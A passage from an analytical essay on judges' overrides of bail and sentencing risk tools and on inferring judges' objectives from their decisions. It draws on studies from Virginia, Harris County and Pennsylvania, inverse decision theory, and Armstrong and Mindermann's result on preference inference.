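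Still, Stevenson and Doleac's own reading seems the most plausible. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and every state has a separate justice system for children. It would be odd if judges followed this tradition only because they didn't know that young people reoffend more. They were probably acting on a view of blame, which the score leaves out.

Judges' departures also disadvantaged Black defendants, who got sentences about 13% longer than other defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. No accepted aim of sentencing justifies this gap, so it looks like error or prejudice. An analyst who treated every departure as evidence of a judge's legitimate aims would have to treat this gap as evidence of them too.

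### What full compliance would have done

After the tool arrived, defendants under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) estimated in a simulation that this relative increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the tool. They concluded that judges' discretion had shielded young people from most of the increase.

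The later appendix gives a wider range because "following the tool" can mean several things. The tool recommends diverting low-risk people, but it doesn't recommend a particular sentence for anyone else.

| Simulated rule for low-risk people | Simulated rule for everyone else | Change in incarceration, all eligible people | Relative change, people under 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No custody | The sentence they actually got | −19.3 points | +12.1 points |
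| No custody, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines said prison | The sentence they actually got | −7.3 points | +7.6 points |
| No custody, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines said prison | The average sentence for their score and guideline range | +4.7 points | +11.4 points |
| No custody | The average sentence for their score and guideline range | −7.3 points | +15.8 points |

The last row most closely matches the 2019 simulation, so its 15 points is near the top of the range. The actual effect in the appendix ranges from 3.9 to 4.9 points, depending on the years and comparison groups.

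In the first row, nobody gets a longer sentence than the judge imposed. The gap between young and old still widens by 12 points, because most of the people the tool would free are older. So a large part of the difference between 4 points and 15 comes from judges' refusal to divert low-risk older people, not from mercy for the young. The best evidence for that mercy comes from directly comparing people with the same score.

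Under three of the four rules, strict compliance would also have sent fewer people to jail or prison, as the legislature wanted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say reoffending would probably have risen slightly. Whether judges were right to resist depends on how one weighs those results against treating young people more harshly relative to older people.

Attributing all of these overrides to judges is also a simplification, because some were really the prosecutor's. Only about 2% of Virginia's felony convictions come from jury trials and 10% from trials before a judge alone. The rest are guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor and the defence have already agreed, and prosecutors could see the scores while they negotiated. In some eligible cases, courts didn't complete the assessment.

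### Judges who don't know what is in the score

The tool's influence faded quickly. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and mostly disappeared soon after. The share of low-risk people whom judges diverted fell from 45 to 50% in the early years to 35 to 40% later.

Stevenson and Doleac cite a statewide survey in which only half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results. Another 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. In a related study, one judge who was asked about the tool compared using it to going to psychics.

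Many of the judges also didn't know how the tool worked. Prison Policy Initiative (2018), in *Breaking open the "black box"*, reports that only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with their tool, and 22% were slightly or not at all familiar with it. Virginia publishes the instrument, according to *Assessing Risk*, an account of several studies of the state's judges, so secrecy can't be the reason.

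Megan Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin have described a further problem this creates. A judge who wants to be merciful to a 19-year-old may see a high score, take it as a sign of a hardened offender, and pass a longer sentence. If much of the score came from the defendant's age, the judge has unintentionally punished the defendant for being young, and would have served their own aims better by overriding the recommendation.

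### Overrides at bail

Sentencing has so many legitimate aims that almost any override has some possible defence, whereas bail has fewer aims. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

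Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The recommendations still affected their decisions, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

Angelova and her co-authors then tested whether the overrides made decisions more accurate by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they worked out how many people would have missed court or been arrested if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the tool's designers only in being stricter or more lenient will match the algorithm on this test, while a judge with useful private information will beat it.

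The selective labels problem arises here too, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained. The researchers handled it much as Arnold and colleagues did, by extrapolating from the judges' results to what would happen if everyone were released. They did this separately for a range of score cutoffs, each time estimating the result for the defendants who scored below the cutoff.

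About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the share of released people who missed court or were arrested by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking people to release at random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

It sounds impossible for experienced judges to do worse than chance, but the basic figures point the same way. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimate that if everyone had gone free, the figure would have been only 14.7%. For both numbers to be right, the people in jail must have been safer than the people outside:

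$$\frac{14.7 - 0.83 \times 15.9}{0.17} \approx 8.8\%.$$

This last number is very uncertain, because a one-point error in the 14.7 would change it by about six points. But even if the detained people were only as risky as the released ones, the judges' selection would have achieved nothing.

### Is it really error?

Poor results rule out useful private information for most of these judges, but they could reflect either error or another aim. By law, judges in this city may consider facts about a defendant only if those facts bear on the risk of missed court dates or new arrests. An override that leads to more of both therefore fails by the only standard the law allows. Angelova and her co-authors note that the same argument wouldn't work at sentencing.

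Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges keep to such limits. If judges dislike jailing teenagers and young adults at sentencing, they probably dislike it at bail too, whatever the statute says. In that case, bail studies, including the New York one, may have counted mercy toward young defendants as bad prediction.

Angelova and colleagues give a partial answer by repeating their test within age groups. Suppose a judge ranks the people within each group perfectly but, out of mercy, releases 95% of young defendants and 75% of older ones. This judge could look bad in the full data, but would do at least as well as the algorithm among young defendants at a 95% release rate and among older defendants at a 75% release rate. Testing within groups therefore removes the effect of a general preference for the young.

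Most judges still failed the test. When the researchers also split the cases by race, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in each subgroup. It made little difference which kind of misconduct a judge cared about. When the researchers weighted each kind by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A concern for racial equality doesn't explain the results either, because the more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

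So mercy for the young can't explain most of the poor performance. As in New York, judges could have been acting on family circumstances that the data leave out, but in this city they had little chance to learn about them. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video, generally lasted less than five minutes and seldom included questions to the defendant.

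There is also some direct evidence of error. The researchers divided the judges into a group likely to do worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. Both groups overrode it about equally often and used the facts behind the score in much the same way. They differed in what they did with everything else:

- The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, though neither fact says much about risk. They were readier to release people whose report listed a real warning sign, such as a threat to a victim.
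- They were 9.9 percentage points more likely to demand money bail, which requires a guess about what the defendant can pay.
- After handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them over the next four shifts. The stronger judges didn't change.

The last result is the most convincing. A stranger's crime shouldn't change what a judge thinks other defendants deserve, but it might make the judge more afraid, for a few days, of being blamed for the next such crime. Avoiding that blame would be an aim of a kind, though not one that any court would defend.

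Error seems to be the main reason for these bail overrides, while leniency to the young in Virginia mainly reflects another aim. That difference makes sense, since sentencing judges are supposed to consider blame. The bail result also comes from a court where judges learned almost nothing from meeting the defendant. A judge who spends an hour on a case might have better private information, but would also have more chances to be swayed by things unrelated to risk.

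### Recommendations as cover

So far we have treated the judge's aims as fixed and the score as information. But a recommendation can also change the personal consequences a judge faces for a decision.

Suppose a judge would privately accept two needless detentions to prevent one harmful release. This implies detaining anyone with a risk above 33%. But if a released defendant commits a crime, the newspapers will want someone to blame, while nobody will notice a needless detention. Fear of this blame doubles the number of needless detentions the judge will accept to four, which lowers the threshold to 20%, so a defendant with a 25% risk stays in jail. Now the court introduces a tool that recommends releasing this defendant. The judge still believes the risk is 25%, but can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong. If that removes the fear, the threshold returns to 33% and the defendant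 is released.

The economist Alex Albright found an effect of this kind among bail judges in Kentucky. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that this is consistent with recommendations changing the downsides of a decision, separately from any information they give about risk.

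In 2001, Virginia added a tool for sex offenders to the one it had for nonviolent offenders. The new tool could only make the guidelines harsher. A high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Judges gave longer sentences to people just above the first cutoff than to people just below it. But after the tool was introduced, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24%.

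The tool gave no probabilities, so judges can't have learned from it that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac prefer the explanation that a low score protected judges, and several judges said so in interviews. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Judges can lose their jobs over lenient sentences. In 2016 a California judge, Aaron Persky, gave a Stanford student six months in jail for sexual assault, and voters later removed him from office.

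A recommendation to detain could also discourage judges from releasing people, since a judge who goes against it is more exposed to blame than one who had no recommendation. So a tool that only recommends leniency might have quite different effects from one that also recommends detention, even if both rank people equally well.

A score's effect may also depend on judges' attitudes to particular groups. In an experiment by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues, cited by Stevenson and Doleac, practising judges read case descriptions and chose sentences. Giving them risk information widened the sentencing gap between richer and poorer defendants, possibly because it brought negative stereotypes about poor people to mind. Results may differ in real courts. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across Virginia as a whole. But among the judges who seemed to respond most to the tool,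 Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants', partly because judges were more willing to excuse a high score when the defendant was white.

### How much difference the tools make

In most laboratory studies people only make predictions, so the studies can't show how a score affects a judge's other aims. They do show that people take limited notice of advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw the algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but still much less accurately than the algorithm. The advice also affected Black and white defendants differently when their risk was high.

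The best evidence on real decisions should come from randomised trials, and the first in a working court tested the Public Safety Assessment. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the trial on 1,891 cases and showed judges the assessment in a random selection of them. Judges who had a recommendation made the recommended decision 70% of the time, though they would often have made the same decision without it. Rates of needless severity and harmful leniency did not differ significantly between cases with and without the assessment, and this held for men and women and across races.

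The trial that produced this null result would probably have detected a cut of a quarter in bad outcomes, the size of the gain that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York, but it could easily have missed a cut of a tenth. Close to 30% of defendants had one of the main bad outcomes. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 4 percentage points between them.

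In the trial, in contrast to the mid-Atlantic city, judges without the assessment made fewer mistakes about reoffending than they would have made by following its recommendations, mainly because these called for cash bail too often. The two findings are compatible. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranks people, and a tool can rank people well even if its recommendations are too strict.

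Older studies without randomisation look more favourable to risk tools. A meta-analysis of 22 of them found that the tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and slightly less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small, but the first would take a court that locks up 40% of people down to about 30%, which isn't obviously small. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and places that adopt a risk tool often change other things at the same time.

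Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They also found no sign that judges rely too heavily on them, a common fear among lawyers. We would expect modest effects if judges have aims that the scores leave out, but also if the scores add little to what judges already know, or if judges wrongly trust their own judgment over the scores. All three probably played a part in Virginia, but we can't tell from a tool's average effect how much each mattered.

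## How can a judge's objective be inferred from past decisions?

We can learn more about what judges want from their individual decisions than from a tool's average effect. Suppose a judge releases a defendant with a 20% risk of missing court and detains an otherwise similar one with a 30% risk. The judge probably thinks a harmful release is between two and four times as bad as a needless detention. Inverse decision theory uses this kind of reasoning to infer a person's loss function, meaning how bad they consider different errors relative to each other, from their decisions under uncertainty.

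Kalatu Davies, Richard Swartz and colleagues introduced inverse decision theory in the mid-2000s, for doctors who decide on a treatment after seeing a few test results. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out when it succeeds and how many decisions it needs. They treat it as a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a researcher watches someone act over time and looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour. Usually, many different rewards explain it equally well. Inverse decision theory is less ambiguous because it covers only separate choices between two options. In a bail case, for example, the judge releases or detains a defendant who either would or wouldn't miss court if released.

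### From threshold to cost

Each of the four possible results can have its own cost. Here is a made-up example:

| | Defendant would appear | Defendant would miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 13 |
| Detain | 4 | 1 |

Detaining someone who would have missed court still carries a loss of 1, because jail is expensive and unpleasant. If $q$ is the probability of missing court, detention has an expected loss of $4(1-q) + q$ and release has an expected loss of $13q$. Detention has the lower expected loss when $q$ is above 25%.

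Only two differences matter here. Detaining someone who would have appeared costs 4 more than releasing them, and releasing someone who would miss court costs 12 more than detaining them. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any four costs reduce to a single number in this way, as long as the right decision always costs less than the wrong one. Let $c$ be the cost of a needless detention and $1-c$ the cost of a harmful release. A judge who minimises expected cost detains when

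$$c\,(1-q) \le (1-c)\,q, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad q \ge c.$$

So the judge's threshold equals $c$, the relative weight of a needless detention. This is the earlier threshold rule, with $c = 1/(1+k)$, now used to infer the weights from the threshold. A judge who switches from release to detention at a 25% risk has a $c$ of 0.25, so a harmful release counts 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as much as a needless detention. If the judge switched at 10%, a harmful release would count nine times as much.

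We can't infer each of the four costs from a judge's decisions, because different costs can lead to the same choices. Multiplying every cost in the table by ten wouldn't change any decision, and neither would adding 5 to both costs in the right-hand column.

### Why close calls reveal the most

Each release at risk $q$ implies that the judge's $c$ is higher than $q$, and each detention implies that $c$ is at most $q$. Suppose a judge has released defendants with risks of 8%, 14% and 22%, and detained two with risks of 31% and 60%. Then $c$ must lie between 22% and 31%, so the judge weighs a harmful release between 2.2 and 3.5 times as heavily as a needless detention. The decisions at 8% and 60% do not narrow this range. A new case at 26% would roughly halve it, whether the judge released or detained the defendant.

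If judges knew for certain who would come to court, they would all make the same decisions regardless of $c$. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller who might have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision reveals nothing about how someone weighs freedom against public health. When the traveller has symptoms but no test result, people will disagree, and their choices show how they weigh the two. Laidlaw and Russell prove that without uncertainty, no method can determine $c$, however many decisions it uses. This may be surprising, because uncertainty seems to give an observer one more thing to work out.

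### How many decisions it takes

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable error in the estimate of $c$, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of a larger one. For a judge who always follows the threshold rule, it is enough to observe

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions. Here $p_c$ is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. At least a share $p_c\,\varepsilon$ of defendants must have a risk within $\varepsilon$ above $c$, and at least the same share must have a risk within $\varepsilon$ below it.

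The formula follows from the argument about close calls. The estimate is accurate once the sample contains a defendant from each of these two narrow bands, because the judge detains the one above the threshold and releases the one below. The chance that $m$ cases all miss a given band is at most $e^{-m p_c \varepsilon}$. Requiring this bound to be at most $\delta/2$ for each band gives the formula.

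If we allow a 5% chance that the error exceeds 0.05, 74 decisions are enough when $p_c$ is 1, which puts 5% of defendants in each band. If $p_c$ is 0.2, only 1% fall in each band and 369 decisions are needed. The 62 bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city averaged about 610 cases each, so individual judges can decide enough cases to meet these requirements. Laidlaw and Russell show that no other method could improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

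But an error of 0.05 in $c$ can produce a large error in the cost ratio. If the true $c$ is 0.25, the estimate could fall anywhere from 0.20 to 0.30, which gives a ratio between 2.3 and 4. If the true $c$ is 0.10, the same error gives a ratio between 5.7 and 19. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes five times as many decisions.

The formula also assumes that the analyst knows every defendant's true risk. At bail, the analyst has to estimate the risk of detained defendants because of the selective labels problem, and any errors would carry over to $c$.

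A more basic difficulty is that real judges don't follow a single threshold. If a judge releases someone with a 50% risk and detains someone with a 20% risk, no value of $c$ fits both decisions. New York's bail judges often made both kinds of decision.

### Judges who ignore some of the facts

Some of these contradictions disappear if the judge pays attention to only part of the file. Suppose a judge looks at the charge but never checks whether the defendant has missed court before, as a third of defendants have.

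| Charge | Risk, no earlier missed date | Risk, earlier missed date | Average risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 10% | 40% | 20% | release everyone |
| Burglary | 15% | 60% | 30% | detain everyone |

An analyst who used the full file would see that the judge released a defendant with a 40% risk and detained one with a 15% risk, and no value of $c$ would explain both decisions. If the analyst knew what the judge ignored, they would use the average risks instead and conclude that $c$ is between 20% and 30%.

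Laidlaw and Russell prove that the same formula for the number of decisions applies here if $p_c$ now refers to risk estimated from the facts the judge uses. So if we know which facts the judge ignores, the judge's inattention need not increase the number of decisions required. But a judge who uses few facts may have few close calls. In the table, every defendant has an average risk of either 20% or 30%, so even a million cases wouldn't narrow the range further.

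Inferring the judge's objective is harder if the analyst doesn't know which facts the judge ignores, because the analyst must then search for a combination of facts and threshold that reproduces the decisions. Laidlaw and Russell's bound for this situation grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, so cutting the error from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about 25 times as much data. They give the bound only up to constants, so it doesn't yield a specific number comparable to the figure of 74. If the judge relies on only a few of the recorded facts, the data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the total number of recorded facts.

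The method can also fail completely when the analyst doesn't know which facts the judge ignores. Two judges who ignore different facts and have different values of $c$ might make the same decision in every case. Laidlaw and Russell exclude this with a technical condition. Roughly, if a rule based on other facts nearly matches the judge's decisions, some such rule must still nearly match them when the judge's $c$ changes a little. An analyst would find this condition hard to verify for a real judge.

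Assuming only that judges are nearly optimal, without specifying their errors, isn't enough to find $c$. Suppose only 1% of defendants have a risk between 40% and 60%. A judge with a $c$ of 0.6 who detains all of them by mistake loses almost nothing, and makes the same decisions as a judge with a $c$ of 0.4. The method therefore needs a fairly specific account of the judge's errors, and it could still give the wrong $c$ if the judge has mistaken beliefs about what the facts imply.

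### Separate thresholds for separate groups

An analyst can group a judge's decisions by race or any other recorded variable and estimate $c$ for each group. Suppose $c$ is 0.25 for white defendants and 0.20 for Black defendants. The judge detains Black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants. The judge acts as if a needless detention were a third as bad as a harmful release when the defendant is white, but only a quarter as bad when the defendant is Black.

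Comparing $c$ across groups tests for double standards more directly than comparing detention rates or false positive rates. Laidlaw and Russell show that if $c$ is the same for every group, the judge's decisions satisfy sufficiency, the standard that COMPAS's maker defended. If $c$ differs between groups and some defendants' risks lie between the values, the decisions violate sufficiency.

But equal thresholds don't show that a judge is fair. The malicious official in the earlier example applied the same 30% threshold to everybody but read only Black defendants' records. An apparent difference in thresholds is also ambiguous, because it might come from biased predictions. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) sets out a model in which both a judge's threshold and predictions can depend on the defendant's group.

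Williams and Kolter (2021), in *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions*, fitted a cost ratio of this kind to real decisions. They collected court records from Philadelphia and Allegheny counties in Pennsylvania, covering 2016 to 2019, and studied the 50 most active magistrates. In their model, cash bail makes defendants more likely to come to court, but some can't pay and stay in jail. Let $p_0$ be the chance of a missed court date without cash bail, $p_1$ the chance with it, and $u$ the chance that the defendant can't pay. The magistrate should set cash bail if

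$$\tau\,(p_0 - p_1) \ge u,$$

where $\tau$ is the cost of a missed court date divided by the cost of jailing someone who can't pay. If cash bail would cut missed dates from 15% to 10% and 40% of defendants couldn't pay, a magistrate would need a $\tau$ of at least 8 to justify it.

The median $\tau$ was 19.51 for Black defendants and 8.82 for white defendants, and nearly every magistrate had a higher $\tau$ for Black defendants. If 40% of defendants could not pay, a magistrate with a $\tau$ of 8.82 would want cash bail to prevent at least 4.5 missed court dates per 100 defendants, while one with a $\tau$ of 19.51 would accept 2.1. As a check, Williams and Kolter also compared felonies with misdemeanours and the four seasons with each other. As they expected, $\tau$ differed between felonies and misdemeanours but varied little by season.

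The direction of the racial gap is more convincing than the size of the ratios. To allow for inconsistent decisions, the model gives a probability of cash bail instead of a strict rule. When the two costs are equal, that probability is 32%. In the example above, the probability reaches 90% only when $\tau$ is about 59, although any $\tau$ above 8 would justify setting cash bail every time. A very high $\tau$ may therefore mean only that a magistrate sets cash bail in most cases. The model also fits poorly for magistrates who set cash bail in fewer than 20% of cases.

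Williams and Kolter assume that magistrates use cash bail only to get people back to court, not to punish them. Their model leaves out new arrests because the court records didn't identify them reliably. If magistrates were also trying to prevent crime, and thought it more likely in one group, the model would wrongly attribute their bail decisions to greater concern about missed court dates. Williams and Kolter found a higher $\tau$ for men than for women, and suggest that magistrates may have been thinking about child care, which would be another omitted aim. Omitted payoff bias can therefore affect estimates of a judge's objective as well as evaluations of the judge's decisions.

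### Several aims at once

The obvious remedy is to include more aims and estimate a weight for each. Suppose a judge cares about missed court dates and violent arrests, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and detains when

$$w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 \ge 1,$$

where 1 is the cost of a detention. Among defendants charged with theft, the judge switches to detention when the risks reach 20% for a missed date and 2% for a violent arrest. Many pairs of weights fit this. The judge might care only about missed dates, with a $w_1$ of 5, or only about violence, with a $w_2$ of 50.

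The analyst can identify the weights by adding a group of defendants with a different mix of risks. Suppose that, for defendants charged with assault, the judge switches between release and detention when the risk of a missed court date is 10% and the risk of a violent arrest is 3%. The only weights that fit both groups are then 2.5 for a missed court date and 25 for a violent arrest. This method needs defendants whose two risks don't rise and fall together, and they could be hard to find at bail, where people who miss court also tend to get arrested.

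More weights also mean more choices for the analyst. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) addresses the general problem of estimating weights from decisions. When an objective is a weighted sum, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best decisions unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. When no weights fit perfectly, the estimates depend on how the analyst measures the misfit. For example, a judge with a $c$ of 0.25 might release one person with a 26% risk and another with a 90% risk. Counting errors treats the two releases as equally bad, but by the judge's own standard the loss is $q - c$, which makes the second 65 times as bad. Using this second measure would give a few extreme decisions much more influence on the estimate.

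Economists have developed a method for estimating several weights in public policy. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, ask why a policy puts one person ahead of another. It might be because that person benefits more, or because the policy gives that person's welfare more weight. To separate the two, they first estimate how much each person gains on each outcome. Then they look for the weights that would explain the actual ranking. In simplified form, the value of helping person $i$ is

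$$\omega_i\,(\lambda_1 g_{i1} + \lambda_2 g_{i2} + \dots),$$

where each $g$ is the person's gain on one outcome, each $\lambda$ is the weight on that outcome, and $\omega_i$ is the weight on people like $i$.

Their example is PROGRESA, a Mexican programme launched in 1997 that gave cash to poor households. It reached 506 villages in stages as part of a randomised evaluation, so the researchers could estimate its effects on consumption, school attendance and children's health. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), an article by the same three researchers, reports the results. The programme's poverty score ranked indigenous households about 60% higher than others, but these households also gained much more from the money. After accounting for this, the researchers found an implied weight on being indigenous of −0.17, so if anything the programme slightly disfavoured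 them. It did favour poorer and larger households, and those whose head had less education. Its choices also implied a higher value on consumption than the households themselves placed on it.

The same reasoning could apply to a court with limited prison places. Suppose it imprisons 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds at the same rate, even though imprisoning a 20-year-old prevents twice as much crime. The equal rates would imply that the court puts extra weight on keeping young people out of prison. In Virginia, judges were more lenient to people under 23 than to older people with the same risk score. The method could estimate how much additional crime the judges were implicitly willing to accept for that leniency, but not whether they thought young people less to blame or more likely to reform, or simply felt sorry for them.

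Inferring objectives is also harder for courts than for PROGRESA, which ranked households by a fixed formula and had experimental data on the outcomes. Researchers can at least try to estimate prison's effect on crime, but what an offender deserves isn't an effect of anything. A fitted model could represent it only as a weight on recorded facts such as the charge or the offender's age. Remorse usually isn't recorded, so its influence would be left unexplained by the model or would distort the weights on facts that correlate with remorse.

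People also reveal their aims by what they do before deciding. In *Inverse Active Sensing*, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020) use the tests someone orders, and when they stop testing, to infer the separate weights that person gives to accuracy, speed and the cost of information. A doctor who orders another scan before making a diagnosis probably thinks the extra accuracy is worth the delay. The paper's applications are in areas such as medicine and hiring, but a judge who postpones a hearing to get a psychiatric report gives similar evidence.

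The Pennsylvania study, with its single ratio, seems to be the closest that anyone has come to this with court decisions.

### Recovering a rule instead

Finding a rule that reproduces a judge's decisions is much easier than finding the objective behind them. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Since a 2019 court settlement, most people arrested there for misdemeanours have gone home without a bail hearing. The exceptions include domestic violence, repeat drunk driving and new offences by people already on release. In these cases, a magistrate chooses between a personal bond, which requires no money up front, and a secured bond, which does.

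The researchers used 22,361 hearings before 21 magistrates between 2020 and early 2025. The magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5% of them. For each magistrate, the researchers generated every small decision tree that came within 1% of the best possible fit. Each tree had at most five questions in a row, about facts such as age, past warrants and pending cases. For some magistrates, this produced more than a thousand nearly equivalent trees.

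In about 18% of decisions, every tree for that magistrate made the wrong prediction. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these "unexplainable" cases and found three causes. Some forms contained mistakes, such as ticks in two incompatible boxes. In other cases, the magistrate knew about charges or custody outside the county. The rest depended on details missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been.

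Manchanda and colleagues then removed all the unexplainable cases and fitted one tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. The trees were right 75% to 100% of the time, and at least 85% of the time for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The researchers conclude that the magistrates generally behave algorithmically.

That conclusion seems too strong, because they measured accuracy only after discarding the cases that good trees couldn't predict. For a magistrate with the average share of discarded cases, a tree that predicts 85% of the remaining cases correctly is right on only 70% of all cases. Before those cases were discarded, the best trees' accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%. Dropping cases with mistakes on the form is reasonable. But the violence of an assault is a real reason for a decision, and someone trying to learn what magistrates care about should especially want to keep the cases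 where it mattered.

The study's other main finding is that the magistrates follow different rules. Age mattered for all 21 magistrates and past warrants for 19, while being African American was among the 15 most important variables for 12. The trees for Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite results in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. In matched pairs of similar cases, a single magistrate made the same decision in both about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time.

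They describe 55% as close to random guessing, but that depends on how they chose the pairs. Since magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, two decisions picked at random would match 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement may also come from the cases, which differed somewhat between magistrates. A model predicting the magistrate from the facts of a case had a balanced accuracy of 12.7%, compared with 4.8% by chance. Still, differences as large as the one over young defendants suggest that an analyst should estimate a separate objective for each magistrate, because a pooled estimate might describe none of them.

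### Why a rule is not yet an objective

Some of the Harris County trees include a branch in which people with an ICE hold, a request from the federal immigration authorities to keep someone in custody, get a personal bond. The paperwork suggested that magistrates typically expected the immigration authorities to deal with these defendants, so a personal bond wouldn't free them. Taken as a statement of the magistrates' values, the branch would instead suggest that they were especially lenient towards immigrants. If the immigration authorities stopped collecting people, the magistrates would probably start demanding money, and the old tree would predict their decisions badly.

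An inferred objective should still apply when circumstances change. Suppose a judge detains everyone with two or more missed court dates, because such people have a 30% risk of missing another and the judge's $c$ is 0.25. The court then starts sending text reminders, which cut that risk to 15%. A program that had learned the judge's rule would go on detaining these defendants, while one that had learned $c$ and had up-to-date risk estimates would release them. Knowing $c$ also helps if the judge has been ignoring relevant facts. A copy of the rule would repeat that mistake, but someone who knows $c$ can compare it with a risk estimate based on the full file.

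Several rules can also fit the same decisions equally well. One good tree for Judge 17 uses the defendant's age, while another uses medical conditions instead. Both predict the magistrate's decisions but would suggest quite different accounts of what the magistrate cares about. Manchanda and colleagues deal with this by averaging each variable's importance over many models. These averages show which facts help to predict decisions, but not why. A magistrate might treat people under 25 differently because of their risk, or because of a belief that they deserve another chance.

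To infer an objective from a rule, the analyst needs to know what happened to the defendants. The Harris County study predicts only decisions, though it notes that good data on reoffending would let researchers test the magistrates' rules against outcomes. With such data, an analyst could estimate the risk in each branch of a magistrate's tree. If the magistrate grants a personal bond in every branch where the risk is below 22% and refuses it in every branch where the risk is above 31%, the rule is consistent with a single cost ratio, which the analyst can estimate. If the magistrate refuses a branch with a 12% risk and releases one with a 40% risk, no single ratio fits, and the magistrate either has some other aim or is wrong about the risk.

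## Can the data tell a different aim from a mistaken belief?

Suppose a judge thinks a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, and so means to detain anyone whose risk of missing court is 25% or more. But the judge underestimates every risk by half. A true risk of 50% seems like 25%, so the judge detains only defendants whose true risk is at least 50%. An analyst who applied the threshold rule to accurate risk figures would conclude that the judge considers the two errors equally bad.

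A second judge, who has accurate beliefs and considers the errors equally bad, would make the same decision as the first in every case. Their decisions would differ only if something changed, such as the court giving both of them accurate risk scores that they believed. The first would then start detaining people with risks between 25% and 50%, while the second would decide as before.

Many other judges would fit the same record. A judge who switches at a true risk of $t$ could place any relative weight $c$ on needless detention, as long as the judge mistakes a risk of $t$ for a risk of $c$. For example, a judge with a $c$ of 0.10 who mistakes 50% risks for 10% risks would also switch at 50%. Observing more cases improves the estimate of $t$ but doesn't narrow down $c$.

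### Why simpler explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which is about machines that learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which gives how much the person wants each result, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's false beliefs, biases and habits. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$.

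Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. The theorem holds even if the observer can already predict everything the person will do. Unlike the harmless ambiguity about the scale of a judge's costs, this ambiguity is damaging because the rival reward functions can imply opposite decisions.

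Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd planners, because some absurd explanations are very simple. Given any record of decisions, the judge might want nothing and follow a fixed rule out of habit. The judge might also be perfectly rational and want only to make exactly these decisions, or want to avoid making them but be so perfectly irrational as to choose the worst option every time. Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the rule, while a realistic one must also describe the judge's aims and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if we take a realistic explanation and reverse both the judge's aims and the way the judge pursues them, the result is about as complex as the original. For example, the reversed judge might want defendants to miss court but be bad at making that happen.

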